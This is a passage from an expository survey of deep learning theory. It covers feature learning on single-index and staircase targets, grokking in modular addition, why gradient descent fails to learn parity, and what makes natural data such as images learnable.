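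Their proof assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other and that the units use specially chosen polynomials as activation functions. They also tried an ordinary network of 1,024 ReLUs on z³ − 3z. When gradient descent reused the same examples for 16,384 steps, it reached low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d. One-pass SGD didn't find the direction even with more than d² examples.

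However, reusing examples is not enough if the steps are small, because the helpful powers of y in the second update are multiplied by powers of the step size and become negligible. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, proved that as the learning rate of the first step on each batch shrinks, the number of examples needed goes back up to that of one-pass SGD. They also got the benefit without reuse by updating the output layer first, with a large learning rate, and then the hidden layer. A theory based on infinitely small steps would not capture either effect, just as it does not capture the edge of stability.

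If g is even, as with z², no transformation of the label gets the exponent below 2, so the two-step argument doesn't help. In *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied whether many passes can still help. For a loss that rewards correlation with the labels, they proved that full-batch descent, which uses all the data at every step, has no advantage over one-pass SGD when g is z². Both need about d · log(d) examples. A few examples with huge labels dominate the gradient and pull the weights towards themselves. When Kovačević and colleagues capped z² at large values, full-batch descent succeeded with a number of examples proportional to d, while one-pass SGD still needed the logarithmic factor. The gain is modest, since the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7.

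### Staircases

Most useful predictions depend on more than one feature. In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) studied targets that depend on a few unknown coordinates among d, where each coordinate is +1 or −1 at random. Two of their targets are

y = x₁x₂x₃ and y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

Both functions depend on the same three coordinates, and any method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either one. Yet a wide network with one hidden layer can learn the second, but not the first, from about d examples.

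The difference comes from the gradients. Gradient descent changes a unit's weight on xⱼ in proportion to the average of y · s · xⱼ, where s is the slope of the unit's nonlinear function at its current input. At first the weights are tiny and s is almost constant. In the longer target, only x₁ is correlated with the label on its own, so the unit's weight on x₁ grows, and s begins to depend on x₁. The average of y · x₁ · x₂ is 1 because the target contains the term x₁x₂, so the weight on x₂ starts to grow too. Once s depends on the product x₁x₂, the target's last term makes the weight on x₃ grow in the same way.

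With x₁x₂x₃ alone, this sequence never gets started. The weight on x₁ feels a pull only if s already depends on the product x₂x₃, and with random starting weights of about 1/√d that dependence is around 1/d, or 0.001 for d = 1000. All three coordinates have to emerge together, as a direction does when the information exponent is 3. (The target x₁x₂x₃ is a parity of three hidden bits, and parities of many bits are harder still.)

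Abbe and colleagues proved that a target is learnable from about d examples in their setting only if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate. This merged-staircase property is also sufficient, except for rare choices of the coefficients, such as certain symmetric ones. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ has the property, but x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ doesn't, because its last term adds two coordinates at once.

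Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz later extended the idea to larger jumps in *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023). They define the leap of a target as the largest number of new coordinates that any term adds, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. So x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1, and x₁x₂x₃ alone has leap 3. For normally distributed inputs, a Hermite polynomial of degree k in one coordinate has leap k, which makes the information exponent a special case. They conjecture that one-pass SGD needs about d^(L−1) steps to learn a target of leap L, or about d steps if L is 1.

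According to this formula, adding a term to the target can make it much easier to learn. The product of six coordinates has leap 6 and would take about d⁵ steps. If the target also includes the product of the first three coordinates, the leap falls to 3 and the number of steps to about d². For d = 1000, that is about a million steps instead of 10¹⁵.

In one experiment, a network of 300 units was trained on inputs with d = 100 coordinates. The target was the sum of x₁, the product of the first five coordinates, the product of the first nine and the product of the first fourteen. These terms add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new coordinates, which are the sizes of the leaps. The test error stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the network learned another term, after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. At each plateau the weights are near a saddle, and training escapes when the weights on the next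 group of coordinates have grown large enough.

The conjecture covers fully connected networks of any depth, but Abbe and colleagues proved it only for one hidden layer with smooth units, normally distributed inputs, a limited class of targets and a modified SGD that trains the layers separately. Their proof that training moves from saddle to saddle covers only cases where the leaps get larger as training goes on. As with single-index models, the step counts assume that the network sees each example once.

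### The average gradient outer product

The theorems on single-index models and staircases start from a known target. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues looked for a rule that would describe a trained network's features on any data. They proposed one in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) and published a later version in *Science* in 2024.

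Let f be the trained network and ∇f(x) the gradient of its output with respect to the input, not the weights. This vector shows which small changes to the input would change the prediction most. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives a d × d matrix, and averaging that matrix over the data gives the average gradient outer product,

G = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ.

If W is the first layer's weight matrix, WᵀW describes how strongly that layer stretches each direction of the input. The neural feature ansatz is the claim that after training, WᵀW is roughly proportional to G, or to some power of it. In other words, the network amplifies the directions that its predictions depend on most. A similar relation should hold in deeper layers.

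If a network has learned a single-index target, f(x) = g(θ · x), its gradient with respect to x is g′(θ · x)θ, which always lies along θ. G is then a multiple of θθᵀ, so a first layer that obeys the ansatz responds only to the component of x along θ.

The rule also suggests a way to learn features without training a network. A recursive feature machine starts with an ordinary kernel method, whose similarity measure weights every direction equally. After fitting the data, it computes G for the resulting predictor, uses G to give more weight to the directions that mattered most to that predictor, and fits again, repeating the process over several rounds. Radhakrishnan and colleagues obtained state-of-the-art results with this method on benchmarks of more than 150 tabular-data tasks. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes a layered version,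 which applies G and then an untrained random transformation at each layer.

These results show that useful features can be obtained without gradient descent on weights. Whether networks form features by computing G remains unknown, since the ansatz describes only the result of training. Simon and colleagues call the ansatz "heuristic and inexact", though often strikingly accurate about the most important directions, and say that only partial explanations exist.

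One explanation uses weight decay, a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. In 2025 Boix-Adserà and colleagues considered a network that has trained until all the slopes are zero, including those from the penalty. If δ is the slope of an example's loss ℓ with respect to the sums that the first layer computes, then

λW = −(average of δxᵀ).

Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ turns Wᵀδ into the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives

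WᵀW = −(1/λ) × (average of ∇ₓℓ xᵀ).

They call this the Features at Convergence Theorem. It is exact under its assumptions, which include weight decay and a fully converged network. In their experiments, it matched the learned features better than G did, but it doesn't explain how training reaches convergence.

The ansatz also fails for a lazily trained network, whose first layer stays random while its predictions come to depend on particular directions. The exact form of the relation varies even among simple networks. If the two-parameter network has no max function and equal weights, then WᵀW is w₁² and G is w₁⁴, so the first is the square root of the second. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that the power depends on depth in linear networks, and gives examples of nonlinear networks that violate the relation even when their training loss is very low.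 Recursive feature machines also sometimes perform worse than networks, and *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies them to narrow the gap on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

### Modular addition

In one case, researchers have worked out almost completely which features a network learned. Given two numbers a and b, the network must output the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. Hours on a 12-hour clock add this way, so 10 + 5 = 3. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4.

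In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small transformers on part of the table for operations like this one and tested them on the rest. For division with p = 97, the network got almost all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but its test accuracy stayed near chance for about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after about a million. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

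In 2023 Nanda and colleagues took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned addition with p = 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that it used trigonometry. For a few whole numbers k, the network represents a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, which places the numbers around a circle. It then combines the values for a and b according to the identity

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

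and the matching identity for the sine. This gives the angle that belongs to a + b. A circle has no beginning or end, so the remainder takes care of itself. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

With one value of k, the best wrong answers would score 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score. The network used five values and added up the scores, since a wrong answer may score well for one value but not for all five. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing parts of the computation. Removing the parts that belonged to these five frequencies ruined the network's performance, while removing everything else slightly improved it on the test pairs.

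They could then watch the features form gradually, well before test accuracy jumped. In the main run, the network memorised its training pairs during the first 1,400 steps. Over the next 8,000 steps the trigonometric features grew stronger, but test performance remained poor because the memorised answers still interfered. It improved sharply between about 9,400 and 14,000 steps, as the memorised answers faded.

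Weight decay drove this change. Once a network fits its training data, the loss has almost no slope left, but the weight-decay penalty continues to shrink the weights. The trigonometric solution gave the right answers with smaller weights, so the penalty favoured it. In this set-up, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without some form of regularisation. Power and colleagues had also found that weight decay was the most effective of the changes they tried. Whittle and colleagues show that, in a network with two weights, even an extremely weak penalty of this kind moves the weights along the curve of perfect fits after the loss has reached zero. In a larger network, moving among perfect fits can change the predictions on new inputs. Yunis connects grokking with a fall in the rank of the weight matrices, meaning that fewer directions account for most of what each layer does.

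But grokking does not always require weight decay. Also in 2023, Gromov found it on modular arithmetic in a network with one hidden layer, trained by plain gradient descent without any regularisation. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) proposes that in such cases the network first fits the data lazily, with its random starting features, and adapts those features only later. Increasing the output factor α from Chizat's experiment makes the network lazier at the start and lengthens the delay. Weight decay may therefore be one of several slow processes that can replace an early, bad fit with a better one. Other regularisers can shorten the delay. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), one called GrokAlign reduced it from 148 to 97 passes through the data on a simple exclusive-or task.

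Features can form even without gradient descent on weights. In 2024 Mallinar and colleagues trained recursive feature machines on modular arithmetic. Training loss was zero in every round, yet test accuracy jumped from near zero to 100% after a number of rounds. The matrix G had been acquiring the right repeating structure throughout the rounds before the jump.

Networks trained on the same task can learn different features. Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that some transformers trained on modular addition use a different procedure. These transformers also place the numbers on circles, but they average the positions of a and b instead of multiplying their coordinates. Small changes in the architecture can determine which procedure a network learns.

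### The order in which features appear

A network learns the frequencies in modular addition, and the terms of a staircase, one after another. In 2025 Kunin and colleagues proposed a general description of this process, called alternating gradient flows, for networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. At first all the units are dormant, with outputs close to zero. While the loss is on a plateau, they slowly turn towards the directions that would reduce the remaining error fastest. When one of them is well enough aligned, it grows quickly and the loss drops. The active units then readjust, which changes the remaining error and therefore the directions that the dormant units turn towards.

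This description predicts the order, timing and size of the drops, and its predictions matched experiments on several simple architectures. For modular addition with quadratic units, it predicts that the network learns one frequency at a time, starting with the strongest one in the encoding of the numbers. Kunin and colleagues proved that the description becomes exact as the starting weights shrink to zero, but only for one very simple kind of linear network.

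Ren and colleagues showed in 2025 how a network can learn features suddenly and still have the smooth loss curve that is usual for large networks. Their target function is a weighted sum of many single-index functions, each with a different hidden direction, and the weights fall off as a power law. SGD learns each direction abruptly, at a time that depends on its weight. With hundreds of directions, the drops in loss overlap, and the total loss follows a smooth power law.

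Kovačević and colleagues cite 2026 work by Montanari and Wang on targets with several hidden directions. That work derives sharp thresholds for the number of examples at which full-batch gradient descent recovers the first group of directions.

### Shallow networks and an undefined word

Nearly all the theorems about rich training assume one hidden layer and inputs whose coordinates are independent. With one hidden layer, they can't describe how later layers build on the features of earlier ones, which seems to be the most characteristic property of deep networks. Assuming independent coordinates also leaves out most of the structure of a photograph, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Simon and colleagues report that each solvable nonlinear model captures part of the dynamics, and that no unified framework has emerged.

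Researchers don't agree on what a feature is. In a single-index model it is a direction, in a staircase function it is a set of coordinates, and in modular addition it is a wave of a particular frequency. Radhakrishnan and colleagues treat it as an eigenvector of a matrix. Simon and colleagues call the definition of feature learning "much debated" but say everyone accepts that, at minimum, the network's hidden values for a given input must change during training. This requirement excludes lazy training, but a network that memorises random labels can also meet it.

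## Which patterns can gradient descent not find?

Parity is the standard example of a simple rule that gradient descent fails to learn. The input is a string of d random bits, and the label depends on an unknown subset of them, the relevant bits. The label is −1 if an odd number of the relevant bits are ones and +1 if an even number are. For example, if the first, third and fourth bits are relevant, the string 10110 has the label −1 because all three of those bits are ones. Flipping any one relevant bit flips the label.

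A small network can represent any such rule. If s is the number of ones among the relevant bits, the output has to alternate between +1 and −1 as s goes up, and the zigzag function

1 − 2 · max(0, s) + 4 · max(0, s − 1) − 4 · max(0, s − 2) + …

does this with one ReLU per corner, so d hidden units are enough.

Linear algebra can also learn the rule quickly. Each example gives one equation in d unknowns, which are 1 for relevant bits and 0 for the others, with arithmetic that keeps only odd or even. Slightly more than d random examples usually determine all the unknowns, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations in about d³ operations, or 125,000 for d = 50. (This requires correct labels, because a few wrong ones make the equations contradict each other.)

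Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network with 10d hidden ReLUs on random parities. Its accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 it never rose above chance.

### Why the gradient carries almost no information

Let h(x) be the parity to be learned, p(x) the network's output and g(x) the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. If the loss is half the squared error, averaged over all possible inputs, then its gradient is

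average of (p(x) − h(x)) g(x) = average of p(x) g(x) − average of h(x) g(x).

The first term is the same whichever bits are relevant, so all the information about the target is in the second term. For weight j, the second term is the correlation between the parity h and a function gⱼ(x) that doesn't depend on the target.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated. Their product is the parity of the bits that belong to one subset but not the other, which is +1 and −1 equally often. The 2^d possible parities therefore behave like perpendicular vectors of length 1. By Pythagoras, the squared correlations of gⱼ with all of them add up to at most the average of gⱼ², so the squared correlation with a randomly chosen parity is, on average, at most 1/2^d of that. Adding this up over all the weights gives Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' theorem:

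variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/2^d,

where G² is the average squared length of g(x).

For d = 50, the gradient for one target typically differs from the average over all targets by at most 2^−25 of G, or about 3 × 10^−8. Single-precision arithmetic keeps 24 binary digits and can round this difference away. Random batches obscure it even more, because an average over b examples has a relative error of about 1/√b. Each step would need around 2^50 examples, or 10^15, to detect the difference.

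The bound holds at any setting of the weights and for any architecture, so a deeper network doesn't help unless its gradients are extremely large. At any given setting, only a tiny share of the possible targets can change the gradient noticeably. Training follows almost the same path for all the others, so it can't find the right one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that local minima and saddle points don't cause the failure. Partial success doesn't help either, because a guess that gets 24 of the 25 relevant bits right predicts the label no better than chance.

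In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that a whole training run fails. They considered gradient descent that averages over all possible inputs, on a network whose size is polynomial in d, with random noise of variance at least 2^(−d/10) in each step. If d is large enough, fewer than 2^(d/10) steps can't raise the accuracy more than 2^(−d/10) above one half. (The theorem also limits the learning rate and the size of the gradients, but only to exponentially large values.)

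Real training sets are finite, and on n examples two different parities usually appear slightly correlated, by about 1/√n. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extends the negative result to this case, but with a weaker guarantee. It shows that gradient descent fails within any given polynomial number of steps if the training set is large enough and an adversary chooses the small errors in the gradients.

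The problem also occurs when the inputs are not bits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a 2016 theorem by Shamir which shows that the gradient is almost as uninformative when the inputs come from a smooth distribution and the label is a rapidly oscillating wave along an unknown direction.

### Statistical queries

These results are cases of a more general limit on statistical-query algorithms, which Kearns introduced in 1993. Such an algorithm can query the average of any bounded function of the input and the label, with an error of up to a fixed tolerance, but it has no access to individual examples. A gradient is a list of such averages, so gradient descent with limited precision is a statistical-query algorithm. If the possible targets are nearly uncorrelated, each answer can rule out only a few of them, and the algorithm needs a huge number of queries. This limit doesn't apply to Gaussian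 elimination because it uses every example exactly.

The number of possible targets is much smaller if only k bits are relevant and k is known. The variance bound still holds, with the number of possible subsets in place of 2^d. For d = 50 this gives:

| Relevant bits | Possible subsets | Typical difference in the gradient, as a share of G |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | at most 0.7% |
| 5 | 2.1 million | at most 0.07% |
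| 10 | 10 billion | at most 0.001% |
| 25 | 130 trillion | at most 0.00001% |

Abbe and Sandon conclude that the noisy gradient descent they studied, with polynomial limits on its resources, can learn random k-bit parities only if k stays bounded as d grows.

### Progress that the loss does not show

Ordinary training does learn parities when only a few bits are relevant. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of k = 2 to 4 bits out of d = 10, 20 or 30. Every combination of architecture, batch size, loss and weight initialization that they list as robust learned the parity within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials for some learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly like d raised to a multiple of k, which is close to the statistical-query limit of about d^k. The exponent was higher on larger problems.

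The loss and accuracy typically stayed at chance level for most of the training and then improved suddenly. Training does not seem to have been a blind search that eventually got lucky, though it looked like one. A blind search would sometimes succeed early, and Barak and colleagues saw no early success in a million runs. Runs with the same starting weights but different random batches also took about the same time.

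A single ReLU shows what happens during the plateau. Suppose each bit is +1 or −1, the label y is the product of the k relevant bits, and every weight starts at 1. To make the output agree with the label, gradient descent changes weight i in proportion to the average of y · xᵢ, counting only inputs whose bits add up to at least zero. If bit i is relevant, it cancels out of the product, leaving a parity of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, y · xᵢ is a parity of k + 1 bits. The condition on the sum is a majority vote, which correlates more strongly with parities of fewer bits, so the gradient is slightly larger in magnitude for the weights on relevant bits.

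For even k, the gap between the two pulls is about d^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes about d^(k−1) examples. With k = 4 and d near 50, the gap is roughly 0.003 and detecting it takes roughly 125,000 examples, ignoring constants. The conjecture about staircase targets with a leap of k has the same power of d. In experiments, the largest change in any weight from its starting value grew steadily while the loss stayed flat.

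Barak and colleagues also proved that a plateau must occur in a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over a separate group of the bits. The gradient for each relevant weight is the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. This product is tiny at first and grows as the weights grow, so for k of at least 3 and large d, nearly all the training time passes before the error falls below 49%.

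### A network that runs another algorithm

Abbe and Sandon also proved a result that seems to contradict this. For any task that some algorithm can learn from examples in polynomial time, they construct a polynomial-size network, with particular starting weights, on which SGD with one example per step does almost as well as that algorithm. The starting weights don't depend on the target. For parity, the algorithm can be Gaussian elimination.

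The network is in effect a computer. Some parts carry out calculations and are designed so that SGD leaves them unchanged. Other weights serve as memory, and the network controls its own gradients so that each SGD step writes the required values there. A correct prediction produces no gradient, so nothing would be written and the network would miss some examples. Abbe and Sandon solve this by adding random bits to the input, though parity doesn't need them.

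Both theorems hold because the network gets different information in each. The gradient from a single example contains the details of that example, which elimination needs, whereas averaging over all inputs mixes these details together. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows how the effect of averaging depends on batch size. Suppose each entry of the gradient lies between −1 and 1 and the computer rounds it to a multiple of ρ. If the batch size is below 1/(8ρ), SGD can emulate any learning algorithm that works from examples. If it is well above log(d)/ρ², SGD is no more powerful than statistical queries. For ρ = 2^−10, about 0.001, the first limit is 128 examples and the second is a few million.

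Even full-batch gradient descent can emulate other algorithms if the rounding is fine enough. For a training set of 50,000 examples, ρ must be below 2.5 × 10^−6, which takes about 19 binary digits. Emulation depends on whether the effect of a single example is still detectable after averaging and rounding, so the difference between SGD and full-batch descent is less fundamental than it appears.

The special starting weights matter because they contain the learning algorithm. Someone who already knows how to solve parity has written the solution into the network, and gradient descent only stores values in memory as it runs. Ordinary random weights contain no such program. The failure theorem for noisy descent on averages covers every possible start, including random ones. For SGD, Abbe and Sandon proved failure on parity only under extra conditions, such as enough noise added to the starting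 weights and to each step. They conjectured that an ordinary random start is already random enough. The universality theorem therefore doesn't explain why ordinary training works, but it shows that a claim about what SGD can't learn has to specify how training starts.

### Labels for the intermediate steps

Parity becomes easy to learn if the training data also contain the answers to simpler steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with small pictures of a single line that slopes up or down. The network received one or more pictures and had to output the parity of their slopes. Trained on the final label alone, it succeeded for one or two pictures and failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When the loss also included the slope of each picture, the network learned the task for up to four pictures within 2,500 steps.

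Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that supervising intermediate steps can make an exponential difference. They split a parity of d/2 of the d input bits into a tree. The first steps compute parities of two relevant bits, and later steps combine two earlier results until the last step gives the final label. Each step is a two-bit parity, and 50 bits have only 1,225 pairs, so the gradient is informative. During training, the network receives the true answers to earlier steps as input, which is called teacher forcing. A wide recurrent network (one that processes a sequence item by item) then learns the task in a polynomial number of updates.

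A transformer the size of BERT-base, a well-known language model, easily learned the 32-bit task when trained with the intermediate labels. One trained without them had learned nothing after more than two million training steps.

Kim and Suzuki showed that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single gradient step with teacher forcing. The transformer initially attends equally to all earlier positions. Its gradient contains averages of products of three values: the correct answer to a step and two earlier values. If the step is the parity of those two values, the product is 1 on every example. For any other pair, the average over n examples is only about 1/√n in size. With somewhat more than d² examples, where d is the number of input bits, the correct pairs can be clearly distinguished from the rest. The model's design helps considerably, since a fixed function turns the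 sum of two bits into their parity and attention depends only on position.

Their experiments used smaller steps and parities of 32 bits out of 64. Training on the final label alone never did better than chance. Adding the intermediate labels to the loss also failed when the network had to build on its own earlier answers, because errors accumulated. Training succeeded with teacher forcing, or with a filter that blanked out later steps until the earlier ones became informative.

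Wies and colleagues extended their theorem to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, provided that the training data include the output of every logic gate in a circuit that computes the function. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these functions from the final labels alone, so a better optimiser could not make up for missing gate labels. Whoever writes the gate labels must already know how to break the problem down. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of intermediate labels would be enough.

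### Explanations that leave out the data

To explain why networks find the pattern in photographs, a theory must include some property that photographs have and random parities lack. Some explanations of deep learning's success are that large networks have few bad minima, or that the noise in SGD leads to good solutions. Neither claim depends on the data, so both would also predict that a network trained on random parities finds the rule, which it doesn't. Zhao (2026) similarly writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that lower bounds show where explanations of deep learning "must fail or become conditional".

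This objection doesn't affect explanations of low training loss. A large enough network can memorise a finite set of parity examples, just as it can memorise random labels, and the convergence theorems for very wide networks still hold.

The missing property must involve the inputs and not just the simplicity of the rule, since parity has a very short description. If each bit is a one 90% of the time instead of half the time, different parities become correlated. With bits written as ±1, each relevant bit in a five-bit parity then has a covariance of about 0.15 with the label, while the irrelevant bits have none. A few thousand examples are enough to see which bits matter, even though the rule is the same.

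## What is it about natural data that makes it learnable?

Parity with biased bits is learnable because each relevant bit then correlates with the label. Photographs and sentences presumably also have some regularity that makes them learnable, but researchers disagree about what it is. One proposal is that natural images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Other researchers point to power laws in the statistics of images and text, or to the way objects and sentences consist of parts made of smaller parts.

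### Low dimension

A greyscale picture with 1,000 pixels is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and almost every point in that space looks like static. Photographs may lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, of much lower dimension. The difficulty of learning would then depend more on the dimension of that surface than on the number of pixels. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about 50 dimensions for the ImageNet photographs.

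This helps, but not enough. With d = 50 and an error of 0.1, the dimension bound of DeVore and colleagues still gives 10^50 parameters if only the slope is bounded. A million parameters suffice only if the target has at least nine bounded derivatives, which is far fewer than 167 but still a lot to assume of the function from pixels to "cat". The number of examples is also a problem. The distance between neighbours among P random points in d dimensions shrinks only as P^(−1/d). Halving it in 50 dimensions therefore takes 2^50, or about 10^15, times as many examples, while ImageNet has only about 10^7 images.

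Cagnetta and colleagues point out that kernel methods with fixed features can also exploit low dimension and target smoothness. These methods still do worse than deep networks on many standard datasets, so low dimension doesn't explain the advantage of deep networks either.

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Position* that if photographs lie on a manifold, the target has the form h(g(x)), where g turns the pixels into a position on the manifold and h turns that position into a label. If the manifold has few dimensions, h is easy to learn, so all the difficulty is in learning g. Whether an algorithm can learn g efficiently for complex data is an open question.

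### Power-law spectra

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. In photographs, the strength of the waves falls off roughly as a power of their frequency. Simon and colleagues note that many kinds of images and sounds have such power-law spectra. Word frequencies in text follow a similar pattern, Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word is about a tenth as frequent as the most common one.

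A steep spectrum can greatly reduce the number of examples needed for learning. Suppose the target has a million components, component k contributes k^(−1.5) to the error until it is learned, and P examples are enough to learn the first P components. Learning from P examples then reduces the error from about 2.6 to about 2/√P, so 10,000 examples remove more than 99% of the error. If all the components contributed equally, 10,000 examples would remove only 1%.

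But the spectrum of the inputs doesn't determine how the label depends on them, and a label that depended on the weakest components would still be hard to learn. The spectrum also leaves out most of what people see in a picture. If you shift each wave in a photograph of a cat by a random amount, the spectrum stays the same but the result looks like clouds, so whatever identifies the cat must be in how the waves line up.

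### Parts with few inputs

Composition reduces the dimension differently. Suppose a function of 1,024 inputs is structured like a knockout tournament. In the first round, 512 functions each combine two inputs into one number. In the next round, 256 functions combine those numbers in pairs, and so on for ten rounds. The whole function consists of 1,023 parts with two inputs each.

By the same grid count as before, approximating a part with two inputs and a bounded slope to within an error e takes about e^(−2) parameters. If no part magnifies the errors in its inputs, the errors of the ten rounds add up, so a total error of 0.1 requires an error of at most 0.01 per part. Each part then needs about 10,000 parameters, and the whole function needs about ten million. An arbitrary function of 1,024 inputs with bounded slope would need about 10^1024 parameters for the same total error. The exponent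 is now the number of inputs to the largest part, which is two, rather than the total number of inputs.

Danhofer and colleagues call such functions compositionally sparse. Formally, the number of parts must grow no faster than some power of d, and each part must have at most a small constant number of inputs. They cite a 2017 theorem by Poggio and others showing that a deep network with the same layout as the composition needs on the order of d · e^(−2) parameters when the parts have two inputs. A network with one hidden layer needs on the order of e^(−d) in the worst case.

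### What depth adds

Depth-separation theorems give specific functions that a deep network can compute cheaply and a shallow one can't. The simplest example starts with a tent-shaped function of one input between 0 and 1,

t(x) = 2 · max(0, x) − 4 · max(0, x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. It takes two ReLUs. Applying t to its own output gives two tents side by side, and each further application doubles their number. After 20 applications the graph is a sawtooth with 2^20, or about a million, straight pieces, and the deep network that computes it has only 40 ReLUs. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU adds at most one corner to the graph, so the same sawtooth takes about a million ReLUs.

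Telgarsky proved in 2016 that much shallower networks can't even approximate certain functions of this kind unless they are exponentially large. In the same year, Eldan and Shamir found a function of d inputs that a moderately sized network with two hidden layers can approximate well, whereas a network with one hidden layer needs a width exponential in d.

Mathematicians chose these functions to make the proofs work, so they show that depth can matter, but not that it matters for photographs. The proofs also cover only what a network can represent. A sawtooth with a million pieces resembles the rapidly oscillating waves that gradient descent fails to learn, so a small deep network that can represent the sawtooth may still be unable to learn it.

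### Too many functions are compositional

Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. The proof converts the computation into a circuit whose parts are logic gates, each with a small fixed number of inputs. So if a reasonably fast program can recognise cats, some deep network of reasonable size can too.

This answers the puzzle of representation well, and is more informative than universal approximation. But the theorem covers too many functions to explain why gradient descent learns to recognize cats but not to compute parity. Parity is compositionally sparse too, since a tree of two-input exclusive-ors can compute it. Danhofer and colleagues accept that compositional sparsity isn't sufficient for learning, because there are cryptographic limits on what can be learned from final labels alone.

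*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) objects instead that the property is too rare. It gives the example of a mass that moves under the gravity of many others, whose path doesn't come from a few functions with few inputs each. That is true of an informal version of the idea, but the path does meet the formal definition over a limited period and to limited precision, because a simulation can compute it in small steps, adding the pull of one mass at a time.

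Danhofer and colleagues suggest that a network's architecture might also make compositional functions learnable. They argue that convolutional networks do well because each unit takes input from a small window, not because the windows share weights. They also suggest that the data might help by containing the answers to intermediate steps, as in the training sets that made parity learnable. Unlike a photograph labelled "cat", written text often includes such steps, as in a worked calculation or an argument, so a network that learns to predict the next word gets some of them without anyone labelling them.

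They leave open whether SGD can discover the parts without this kind of help. They cite a 2024 result that SGD can find which inputs a target depends on, but the result covers only the first layer.

### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta and colleagues studied this question with the random hierarchy model, an artificial task that works like a small grammar and whose parts are known exactly. One version has eight classes and eight symbols at each level. Each class can be written as any of eight pairs of high-level symbols, each high-level symbol as any of eight pairs of middle-level symbols, and each middle-level symbol as any of eight pairs of low-level symbols. A program chooses among these pairs at random. The network receives only the resulting string of eight low-level symbols and must predict the class.

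Pairs that stand for the same symbol are synonyms. The researchers choose at random which pairs are synonyms, then keep these rules fixed. With eight symbols there are 64 possible pairs, and each stands for exactly one symbol at the level above.

Generating a string from a given class takes seven choices: one at the first level, two at the next and four at the last. Each choice has eight options, so there are 8^7 strings per class and 8 × 8^7, or about 17 million, in total. These are all the possible strings of eight symbols, so the inputs don't lie on a low-dimensional surface. The target depends on all eight positions, and it isn't smooth, because changing a single symbol can change the class.

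Yet deep networks trained with SGD learned such tasks from a number of examples on the order of

(number of classes) × (synonyms per symbol)^(number of levels).

Here this is 8 × 8^3 = 4,096 examples, or one in every 4,096 possible strings. A fourth level would lengthen the strings to 16 symbols and raise the number of possible strings to about 3 × 10^14, but it would raise the number of examples to only about 33,000.

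### How correlations reveal synonyms

The figure of 4,096 comes from comparing a signal with its noise. The first two positions can be filled by 64 different pairs. Three choices lead from a given class to one of these pairs, so there are 8^3 = 512 routes, or eight per pair on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies from pair to pair by about √8, or 35% of the average, so some pairs are noticeably more common in some classes than in others. Two synonyms, however, have the same number of routes from every class, because they stand for the same symbol and the choice between them comes last. If two pairs are as common as each other within each of the eight classes, they are therefore probably synonyms.

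With P training examples, each combination of a class and a pair occurs about P/512 times. For P = 4,096 that is 8 times, with a random error of about √8, or 35% of the count, which is as large as the differences between pairs. This relative error shrinks as P grows, so the differences are undetectable with far fewer examples and clear with far more.

Gradient descent does this counting without being programmed to. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a single gradient descent step for a simplified network that reads only the first pair. The step changes each hidden unit's response to a pair by an amount that depends only on how often the pair occurred with each class. Once the counts are accurate, synonyms produce the same response, so later layers can treat them as one symbol. Repeating this at each level would reduce the string from eight symbols to four, then to two, and then to the class.

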